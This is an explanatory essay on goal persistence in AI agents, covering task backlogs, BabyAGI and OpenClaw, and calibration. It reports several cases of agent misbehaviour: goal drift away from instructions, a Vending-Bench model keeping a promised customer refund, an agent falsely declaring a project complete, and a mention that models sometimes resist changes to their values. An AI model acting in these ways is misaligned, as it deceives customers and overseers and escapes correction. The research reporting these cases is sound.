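*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured such losses in 44 real coding sessions. Users had stated 269 constraints before compaction, and the summaries preserved about 81% of them. Instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The model can recover a description of the product from the half-finished code, but a rule such as "ask before deleting anything" leaves no trace there, so conditions the agent must maintain are especially at risk.

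Repeated compaction makes this worse. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) simulated a project with 20 constraints and summarized the conversation three times, with more work in between. On average, 46% of the constraints survived correctly and 53% were lost, including a client's veto of a particular database and a legal requirement about where to keep data. The model expressed no uncertainty about the missing constraints and went on with default choices. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that a summary is a new text and can change what seems settled or how cautious the agent should be, so even a constraint that survives may read differently afterwards.

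Goals in different places can also conflict. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt and then exposed them to pressure from the code they were working on. It found that drift from the constraint likely depends on how well the constraint agrees with the model's learned values, how strong the pressure is, and how much context has accumulated.

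### Whether a re-inserted goal belongs to the system

One might object that the stage 4 assistant has no standing goal. Each week the wrapper sends the model an instruction to keep the review current, and the model follows it. On this view, the goal belongs to whoever wrote the instruction, and the model receives 52 separate requests a year.

That description is fair for the model alone, but the product includes the wrapper, which supplies the instruction without anyone having to ask again. If the doctor retyped the same sentence every Monday, she, rather than the product, would be keeping the goal, just as the householder who supplied every temperature since October was keeping the record. Franklin and Graesser also accepted goals that a designer had built in.

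A stored goal must also affect behaviour, because a file can contain a mission statement that changes nothing. To check this with a variant of the reset test, the tester keeps the notes and the input the same, replaces only the text of the goal, and compares the distributions of actions. If "keep the review current" becomes "keep the review under ten pages" and the assistant starts cutting paragraphs, the text is working as a goal. Any ordinary request would pass this test too, so for a standing goal the effect must recur in later sessions without a new request.

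In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind within a single session. For 15 steps, models managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and continued for 10 steps. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the wrapper now sent them the new goal in every call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before answering. When models failed to switch, the record of past actions influenced them more than the official goal did, so reading a system's instructions is not enough to find out what it is pursuing.

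A stricter critic might reply that a real agent has to choose its own ends. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes autonomy in ends, the ability to generate goals, from autonomy in means, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Its definition of agency requires only autonomy in means. The stage 4 assistant has some of this autonomy. It also sets itself small goals, such as obtaining a trial, but those serve a purpose that someone else gave it.

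### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This gives a way to tell from behaviour whether a system is pursuing a goal. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would choose other prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

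Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its actual position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. Its chances are:

- going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
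- going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

An ordinary causal diagram has the arrows D → X → U, because the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it eats. For each of these three variables, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese probability q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can then change one mechanism at a time and see whether the decision rule changes.

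If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two chances swap and a mouse that learns of the change starts going left, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. If instead p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and left is again the better choice. This adds an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. An ordinary physical process shows no such dependence. For example, the way altitude affects air temperature does not change to suit temperature's effects on anything else.

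Both arrows show adaptation, but the mouse wants only the cheese. The experimenter can test this by breaking the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to be fed wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese. Its response to the cheese probability passes the corresponding test, because U has no later effects to remove. That response also disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, as it should if the mouse was adapting for the sake of the outcome. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that it recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

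If a thermostat's heater started to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold and make the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour, the same way. The trained program would usually pursue a different policy only if developers retrained it, so the training process together with its product is an agent, while the finished policy alone generally is not.

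Language models complicate this verdict because their weights are fixed, but they can still respond to new information in their context. Suppose a fault makes the paper database return its worst matches first. The stage 2 workflow still copies the first ten papers. The stage 3 assistant may notice that they are irrelevant and turn to the last page of results. One could describe this as adaptation, or say that the assistant is still following the same fixed rule, which maps irrelevant results to a different action. The two descriptions are equivalent for the same reason that stored state is equivalent to a function of the whole history.

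In their mouse example, Kenton and colleagues keep a change of mechanism in place over many episodes and measure the decision rule after the mouse has had time to learn. By that standard, the stage 4 assistant has a better claim to adapting than the stage 3 assistant, because it could record the fault in its notes and start next week's search on the last page. Miehling and colleagues, who base their definition on Kenton's, are more lenient and count a language model's use of its context as a form of adaptation, but they agree that a thermostat does not adapt.

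### Goals against reflexes

Changing the world is often impractical, and Orseau and colleagues use only observed behaviour. They compare two explanations of the same record. A device responds to inputs by a fixed rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". An agent chooses actions that bring it closer to some goal, with occasional mistakes. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, and both explanations start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

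P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is their probability averaged over all the device rules. The evidence favours a goal-based explanation when M_g is larger than M_d, because goals then predict the behaviour better than reflexes do.

The experiments take place on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device may react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10^14 different rules. An agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon, so there are four possible goals. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a higher probability.

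| Path of the moving object | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent. Even the clumsy path counts as an agent's, because reflexes alone would be unlikely to lead to that balloon. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device, although both explanations are poor, because the method only compares the two with each other.

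The path that changes direction matters most for standing goals. Its score is 30.3 when the method lets the agent switch goals occasionally. If the agent must keep a single goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better. A tester who assumes that a goal never changes may therefore fail to recognize an agent whose goal was replaced halfway through.

The thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description, "heat when it is cold", is about as simple as its goal-based one, "keep the temperature near the setting". For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal-based description is far simpler. Its policy network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of weights, while the goal-based description is just "it wants to win".

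Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to summarize. Second, a method that looks only at what a system did may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The second objection is more serious because more data of the same kind would not help. Their own test avoids this problem, but it requires experiments on the world rather than observation alone.

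### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

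Here π is the system's actual policy, E_π is the average over what the system does under that policy, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the decision is made, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. There is one candidate prediction π* for each achievable average utility. It is the most random policy that achieves that utility, so the only assumption about the system is how competently it pursues U.

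Another mouse illustrates the calculation. It sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time.

1. The best candidate also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
2. A coin toss gives every move a log probability of ln 0.5 = −0.69.
3. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's score.

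A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from U. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making that score negative instead. A system always scores 0 for something it cannot influence.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, the best policy's score for that goal fell. More policies succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. If no new vitamin D trials appear for a year, the review stays current whether or not the assistant does anything, so that year provides no evidence about the assistant's goal.

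For agents that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting the utility function depend on the instruction. Suppose that in March the doctor asks the assistant to look for recent trials, and in April for large ones. If the tester considers only which trials the assistant chose, its behaviour looks inconsistent. If the utility function can also depend on the instruction, the single goal of finding whatever kind of trial the instruction names explains both months. This supports treating a re-inserted instruction as part of the system's goal rather than as an outside disturbance.

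The choice of variables can also make the measure useless. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function always rewards exactly those actions. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore tell us little, so a tester should look at effects such as which trials end up in the review. The tester must also be able to run alternative policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world but much harder in a hospital.

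### Goal-directed without memory

None of these three tests requires memory, and none involves a list of pending tasks. AlphaGo's policy network responds only to the current board, and the mouse that scores 0.69 makes a single decision. Kenton and colleagues require adaptation, but it can come from training or design, and the finished system need not remember anything.

The tests can therefore show that a system pursues a goal, but showing that the goal persists would require repeating them. For example, a tester could calculate the assistant's MEG score for the same utility function in week 1 and week 10, clearing the context in between. A high score in both weeks would be good evidence of a standing goal, especially if the assistant had faced incentives to act otherwise in the meantime.

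### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have mostly studied persistence within single long runs. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each model a goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The models then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered them to change. An email might argue, for example, that a pension fund needed higher returns.

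The drift score compares two runs. If a model puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit its goal in a neutral run, and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps, and models told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding to the prompt that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

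In a harder version, the models were told to earn profits first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of earning profits. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The models failed to sell old holdings that conflicted with the goal more often than they bought new ones that did.

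Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the history. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of responses replaced. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

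Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure. They then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Several others identified the correct goal but did not fully act on it. For instance, some models that took over runs with a planned change of goal invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

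Some of this drift may come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a change of goal. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt did not explicitly mention existing holdings and stopped drifting when the prompt mentioned them. The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from the inherited drift.

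A more important limitation here is that both studies kept the original goal in the system prompt and completed each run in one session, so they tested the aim of one run rather than a standing goal. They also tested only goals given in a prompt. Arike and colleagues point to evidence that models sometimes resist changes to their values without being told to, and leave open whether goals acquired in training would drift in the same way.

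Better wrappers may help a model keep its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift builds up from actions that each look plausible, so a check at the end may find it only after much wasted work. The paper's remedy is a second model trained to watch the run and intervene. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, study a simpler failure, in which an agent told to produce a certain number of valid items stops early or submits duplicates. On tasks made up of separate units of work, agents never succeeded with an ordinary wrapper, or with one that checked for completion before letting them stop. They succeeded in 25–50% of cases with a wrapper that tracked the remaining units.

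## A task backlog and acting without a request

Cai and colleagues' wrapper could track the remaining units of work because someone had fixed their number in advance, but the literature assistant at stage 4 has no fixed number of jobs. It may learn in March that a Norwegian trial exists and in April that two of its tables disagree. Unless it records both as jobs to do, the next session will start without them.

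### Three conditions for a backlog

A system has a backlog if it meets three conditions:

1. It keeps a set of pending tasks that outlasts the session.
2. It adds tasks to the set itself, orders them and removes them.
3. It takes its next action from the set without a new request.

Several familiar things meet only some of these.

| Example | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant's to-do list for one run | The list disappears with the session |
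| A printer's queue | Other people add all the jobs |
| A backup that runs at 2 a.m. every night | A programmer fixed both the task and the time |
| A list of ideas that an assistant opens only when its user asks | Nothing happens without a request |

Some recent agent software also fails the first condition. Docker's tools let an agent schedule instructions for itself, but according to Docker's *Scheduler Tool* page, these run only while the session is running and are lost on restart.

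A web crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, can meet all three conditions. It stores addresses it has not visited yet, adds the links it finds on each page, ranks them, deletes the ones it has dealt with and resumes after a restart. Franklin and Graesser's definition may well count it as an agent, since the pages it requests determine what it reads next, but most people would call it ordinary software. The crawler's tasks are all of one kind and a programmer wrote the ranking rule, whereas the assistant's list mixes emails, searches and corrections, and the model has to work out what each requires. A backlog, like persistent state, is therefore not enough to make something an agent in any demanding sense.

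### Intentions as stored decisions

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need a backlog, because at every moment it could compare all its possible actions and choose the best. Bratman, Israel and Pollack point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. The paper's solution draws on Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

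On this account an intention is a commitment that limits later deliberation. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today has to work out how to get hold of it, and she can ignore options that would prevent her from reading it. She can leave the details open, such as whether to go to the library or the bookshop. But the plan has to be fairly stable, because if she reopens the decision every few minutes, it saves her no thought.

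Bratman and colleagues turn this into a design for a program. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and a second mechanism, the filter override, specifies which conflicting options deserve attention anyway. Suppose the literature assistant plans to spend this week's run rechecking a table of doses and then learns of a new trial that would take up the whole run. There are four possible results:

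| Override triggered? | Would deliberation favour the new trial? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A worthwhile change of plan |
| Yes | No | Time spent deliberating for nothing |
| No | No | Time saved |
| No | Yes | A missed opportunity |

A less sensitive override wastes less time but misses more opportunities. No setting avoids both errors, because the agent would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberating was worthwhile.

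### The belief-desire-intention cycle

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an air traffic control system that sequences arrivals at Sydney airport. The wind may change while the program is calculating a landing order or while the aircraft are following it. Rao and Georgeff reject recalculating after every change, as decision theory would require, because it takes too long. They also reject carrying on to the end regardless, as a conventional program would, because the plan may no longer work. Their system stores its current course of action as a separate part of its state, called its intentions. It also stores beliefs, which are its information about the world, and desires, which are its objectives and may conflict with each other.

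The program repeats a cycle:

1. It generates options from the events that have arrived.
2. It deliberates and selects some of these options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. It executes a step of what it intends.
5. It collects new events from outside.
6. It drops intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The intentions carry over from one cycle to the next, so the program does not have to justify them again. How often it should reconsider them depends on its surroundings. In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff tested this in a simulated grid world by varying how many steps of a plan a program carried out before it reconsidered. Programs that rarely reconsidered did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast. New vitamin D trials appear slowly, so the literature assistant can usually finish what it has started.

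A backlog is useful but not strictly necessary. The assistant could reread the whole review every week and work out what was missing. This would often produce the same tasks, but it would take much more work, and the assistant could not recover a task that left no trace in the review, such as a reply it had promised to someone.

### Lenat's agenda and BabyAGI's task list

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, was an early program that set its own tasks. It explored elementary mathematics, starting with a few hundred rules of thumb and about a hundred concepts, such as sets. Its agenda was a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of prime numbers, each with reasons for doing it. AM calculated each task's priority from the strength of the reasons and the worth of the concept involved. It worked on the top task for a limited time, using its rules to generate further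 tasks. If a rule generated a task already on the agenda, but for a new reason, the task moved up. AM arrived at the natural numbers and the primes this way without anyone requesting them. The agenda lasted for only a single run, so it was not a backlog in the sense used here.

BabyAGI, a short Python script that Yohei Nakajima published in spring 2023, put a language model in charge of a similar list. The user supplied an objective and a first task, and the script then repeated these steps:

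1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Call the model to carry it out, with results from related earlier tasks in the context.
3. Save the result in a database.
4. Call the model again with the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and ask for new tasks.
5. Call the model a third time to put the whole list in order.

In the original BabyAGI script, the prompt for the last step included an instruction not to remove any tasks, so a task left the list only when its turn came. If every completed task led to three new ones, the list would grow by two each round, from one task to 21 after ten rounds. The script kept the list in the computer's working memory, so stopping the script erased the list, although the saved results survived. Since the first version gave the model no tools, "carrying out" a task meant writing text about it. BabyAGI popularized task lists among agent builders,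 but it had no persistent list and no way to discard tasks, both of which a backlog requires.

### Ranking three tasks

AM's priorities and BabyAGI's reordering both answer the question of what to do next. A simple rule is to divide the expected value of each task by the hours it takes:

score = value × chance of success ÷ hours

Suppose the literature assistant has three tasks, each of which is worth something only if it succeeds.

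| Task | Value | Chance of success | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the table of doses | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Search the trial registries | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Obtain the Norwegian trial | 20 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 |

The registry search comes first and the Norwegian trial last. During the search, the assistant finds a current address for one of the Norwegian researchers, which raises the trial's chance from 0.3 to 0.9. Its score becomes 20 × 0.9 ÷ 4 = 4.5, so the trial overtakes the table of doses and becomes the next job after the search. Estimating such chances is a matter of self-assessment.

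The same arithmetic shows when reconsidering is worthwhile. The Norwegian trial ranks above the table only if its chance of success exceeds 0.6, and above the registry search only if it exceeds 0.96. A hint that raised the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 would leave the order unchanged, so it would not trigger a well-designed filter override.

The rule can fail when time is short. Suppose that, after the discovery, the assistant has all three tasks left but only four hours. It would start with the registry search, have too little time left for the Norwegian trial, and recheck the table instead, for an expected value of 4.8 + 9 = 13.8. Spending all four hours on the trial would have given 18. A practical advantage of a list that outlasts the session is that, if unfinished work carries over, the assistant can begin the trial this week and finish it the next.

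### How OpenClaw stores work and wakes up

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project that Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. By March 2026 it had more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than any other software project.

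Its wrapper keeps working between conversations. According to OpenClaw's *Automation* page, a built-in scheduler stores jobs and wakes the agent when they are due. A job to look for new vitamin D trials would run roughly as follows:

1. The scheduler stores the job's instructions, its timing and, if wanted, a small checklist.
2. Something triggers the job. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* page lists a set time, a fixed interval, a calendar rule, the end of a command, and new output from a program that OpenClaw is monitoring.
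3. The wrapper starts a run and gives the model the job's instructions. It also loads the user's standing orders, which are lasting instructions kept in a file.
4. The model works in a tool loop and can update the checklist.
5. It reports what it found, or returns a fixed code that means there is nothing to report.
6. The job waits for its next trigger.

The standing orders can hold a standing goal. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* page recommends them so that the user does not have to prompt the agent for every task. The stored jobs are closer to a backlog, since the agent can create, change and delete them during a chat if the user has the necessary permissions. But the clock or an outside event determines which job runs next, and the system does not compare the jobs with one another.

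OpenClaw's optional *Workboard plugin* gets closer still. It stores tasks as cards, each with a priority and a status such as "backlog", "ready" or "done". An agent with access to the card tools can create cards, split a large card into smaller ones, make one card wait for another, claim a card and mark it complete. A dispatch procedure then picks the ready cards with the highest priority and starts up to three workers on them by default. However, the plugin is off in a new installation, and agents need separate permission to use the card tools. A person also has to start dispatch with a button or a command, because the agent's version does not launch workers. To meet the third condition, the user could add a scheduled job that tells the agent to claim the next card and work on it.

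OpenClaw therefore routinely acts without new requests, but it has a backlog in the strict sense only if someone sets one up. Its developers have reduced the tasks it finds for itself. In July 2026, OpenClaw offered an optional feature that inferred follow-ups from ordinary conversations and raised them later. The developers removed it in the August release, and the update deletes any stored follow-ups. By October, the standard prompt for OpenClaw's half-hourly check, quoted on its *Heartbeat* page, included an instruction not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. The stated purpose is to keep a new installation quiet rather than have it rehash stale conversations.

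### Whether a timer supplies the initiative

Initiative means starting an action without a new request from outside. A sceptic can argue that the initiative belongs to whoever set the timer, so an assistant that runs every Monday has no more initiative than a backup scheduled for 2 a.m. The sceptic is partly right, because if the user deletes the scheduled job and nothing else starts the system, it will never act again, however long its list of tasks.

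A timer determines only when a system acts. The backup has no backlog, so it does the same thing every night. The literature assistant may write to a researcher one Monday and correct a table the next, because it works from tasks that it added itself. Another variant of the reset test can check for this difference by replacing the backlog with a different one, keeping the timer and the instructions the same, and seeing whether the system does something else.

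OpenClaw makes a related comparison automatically. Some scheduled jobs only run one command and compare a number with a limit, for example to warn the user when a disk is at least 85% full. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations* page, the software looks for such jobs in the record of past runs. The record must include both runs that sent a warning and runs that did not, followed by at least four more runs that fit the same rule. OpenClaw then offers to replace the model with a script that sends the same warnings on the same schedule. The sceptic is right about jobs like this, since a timer and a comparison can do everything the model did.

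Some systems can also change their own schedules. In OpenClaw, the model running a recurring job may propose when the next check should happen, within limits set by the operator. If the limits are 15 minutes and four hours and the model proposes ten hours, the wrapper silently changes this to four. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has wider control because it can create, pause, edit and remove its own scheduled jobs, although the documentation describes it as doing so when a user asks.

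A program can change its own schedule without showing much initiative. When OpenClaw fails to fetch information about proposed code changes from GitHub, ordinary code waits a minute before trying again and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to 15 minutes. A programmer anticipated exactly this case. The literature assistant would show more initiative if it read that a large trial was due to report in June, postponed its next search until then and used the free weeks to recheck old tables. A person's timer would still have started the run in which it made that decision, but the assistant would have chosen June because of what it had learned and what it still had to do.

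### What happens in long unattended runs

A system with a backlog may still fail to work through it. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for months. The model has easy individual jobs, which are ordering stock, waiting for deliveries, refilling the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee of two dollars, and it has tools for keeping notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, against $844 for a human who played once, but in the worst of its five runs it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong. Typically the model assumed that an order had arrived when it was still on its way, failed to restock, and then drifted into irrelevant activity instead of checking again. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of space for old messages does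 not explain them.

Newer models do far better. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. But profit only indirectly measures whether a system keeps track of its tasks. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided to keep the money because its instructions were to maximize its balance. A tester who counts only unfinished tasks would mistake this decision for forgetting.

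In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. When an employee questioned its generous discounts, the model announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In Bratman's terms, its intention was not stable, because the decision did not limit what it considered when the next customer asked for a discount.

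Researchers can study task lists more directly in software projects, where they can check which features work. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that had to build a web application over many sessions. The model tended to attempt too much at once and leave features half finished when its context ran out. In later sessions, it sometimes declared the project complete once a good deal of it worked. Anthropic therefore had the model start by writing a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the model read the list and a progress file, then chose one unfinished feature to work on. The only change it could make to the list was to that feature's status.

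This arrangement improves persistence by letting later sessions choose features from the list but not add or delete them, which removes part of what defines a backlog. OpenClaw has safeguards for tasks that stall or fail. Its Workboard flags cards whose worker has shown no activity for 20 minutes and cards that have been stuck for a day. According to the *v2026.8.1* release notes, a recurring job now switches itself off after ten failed runs in a row. These safeguards rely on ordinary software and the user, rather than the model, to notice problems, but they do not show how often tasks go wrong.

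## Self-assessment that changes what the system does

OpenClaw's timers catch stalled tasks, but the literature assistant at stage 4 can also go wrong in ways a timer would not detect. It might copy a dose incorrectly, spend hours on a scan it cannot read, or stop with a third of a table unchecked. To catch these errors without the doctor's help, it has to assess its own work.

### Four judgements about one task

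Suppose the assistant spends this week's run rechecking the table of doses. It can make four judgements about itself:

- Before it starts, it can judge whether the task is within its ability. Some old trials survive only as poor scans, and it may not be able to read the numbers.
- During the work, it can judge how far it has got, for example that it has checked 12 of 20 rows.
- After correcting a row, it can judge whether the new figure is right.
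- At any point, it can judge whether to continue, stop or ask the doctor for help.

A system may be good at one of these and bad at another. The assistant could correct every row it looks at and still wrongly conclude that it has finished, because it overlooked the second page of the table. Whether to stop or ask also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so two systems with the same estimates may reasonably decide differently. These judgements can also inform other decisions. An estimate of success moved the Norwegian trial up the assistant's task list, and Self-RAG, a search system from 2023, judges whether it needs to search.

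### When a confidence score counts

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually outputs a confidence score with its answer. For example, a bank's cheque reader might output "850" with a confidence of 0.93. The score counts as self-assessment as defined here only if the system uses it to decide what to do, such as sending every cheque that scores below 0.98 to a clerk. It doesn't count if the bank books the amount whatever the score.

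Without this condition, every language model would count as assessing itself in every call, since it computes a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities determine the output, but they estimate how the text continues. A model may give "Oslo" a probability of only 60% because "the capital" would continue the sentence equally well, even if it gives almost no probability to any other city.

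Some arithmetic shows how a confidence score can guide a decision. Suppose a correct entry in the dose table is worth 10, a wrong one costs 30, and asking the doctor always gives a correct entry but uses up 2 units of her time, leaving 8. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, acting alone is worth

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

which is more than 8 only if p is above 0.95. If p is really 0.8, acting alone is worth 2 on average, so the assistant should ask. But if it believes that p is 0.97, it expects 8.8 from acting alone and doesn't ask.

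Another variant of the reset test can check whether a judgement affects what the system does. The tester keeps the notes, the goal and the input the same, changes only the recorded judgement, say from 0.97 to 0.6, and compares what the system does next. If its behaviour stays the same over many varied cases, the judgement probably has no effect. A judgement can pass this test and still be inaccurate, just as notes can be persistent state even when they do harm.

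### Checks by a second model or a test suite

Many coding tools have a second model review the first one's work, or run a test suite, which is a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. People disagree about whether this is self-assessment. A student whose exam is graded by an examiner has not assessed herself, and if a programmer wrote the tests, the programmer set the standard.

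Whether a test result counts as self-assessment depends, as with stored notes and goals, on whether one means the model or the whole product. For the model alone, the result is outside information. But if the wrapper runs the tests and the result determines the next step, the product is checking itself. It doesn't matter much who wrote the tests. Someone who weighs herself every morning and eats less when the number rises is monitoring her own weight, even though she didn't build the scales. A human reviewer who reads the code a week later is clearly outside the product.

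So a coding agent can be able to correct its mistakes even if the model it is built on cannot do so alone. Running a program provides information that the model did not have, such as an error message for line 40. A second call to the same model only processes the same text with the same weights, so it may well miss the same mistakes. A check can also be too crude to help, like the simple completion check in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

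### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated chances match how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed at about nine in ten of the tasks to which it gives a chance of 0.9. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is a common way to grade such predictions. For N tasks it is

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of success for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Suppose three systems each attempt four tasks and succeed at the first two.

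| Predictions for the four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.01 |

The system that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here, because it succeeds half the time, but its predictions are useless for choosing between the tasks. The predictions of the system that scores 0.01 also separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, a property called discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

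The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is p and the system reports r, its expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − p), so the expected score is lowest when r equals p. A developer can therefore train on the score without rewarding exaggeration.

### Reflexion in 2023

Reflexion was an influential early attempt to make a language model's judgement of its work change what it did next. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues described it in *Reflexion* (2023), and it works as follows:

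1. A model attempts a task, and the wrapper records every action and result.
2. An evaluator judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a failure, a model reads the record and the verdict and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead.
4. The wrapper stores the note, usually keeping only the last one to three.
5. The next attempt starts from the beginning with these notes in the context.
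6. The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.
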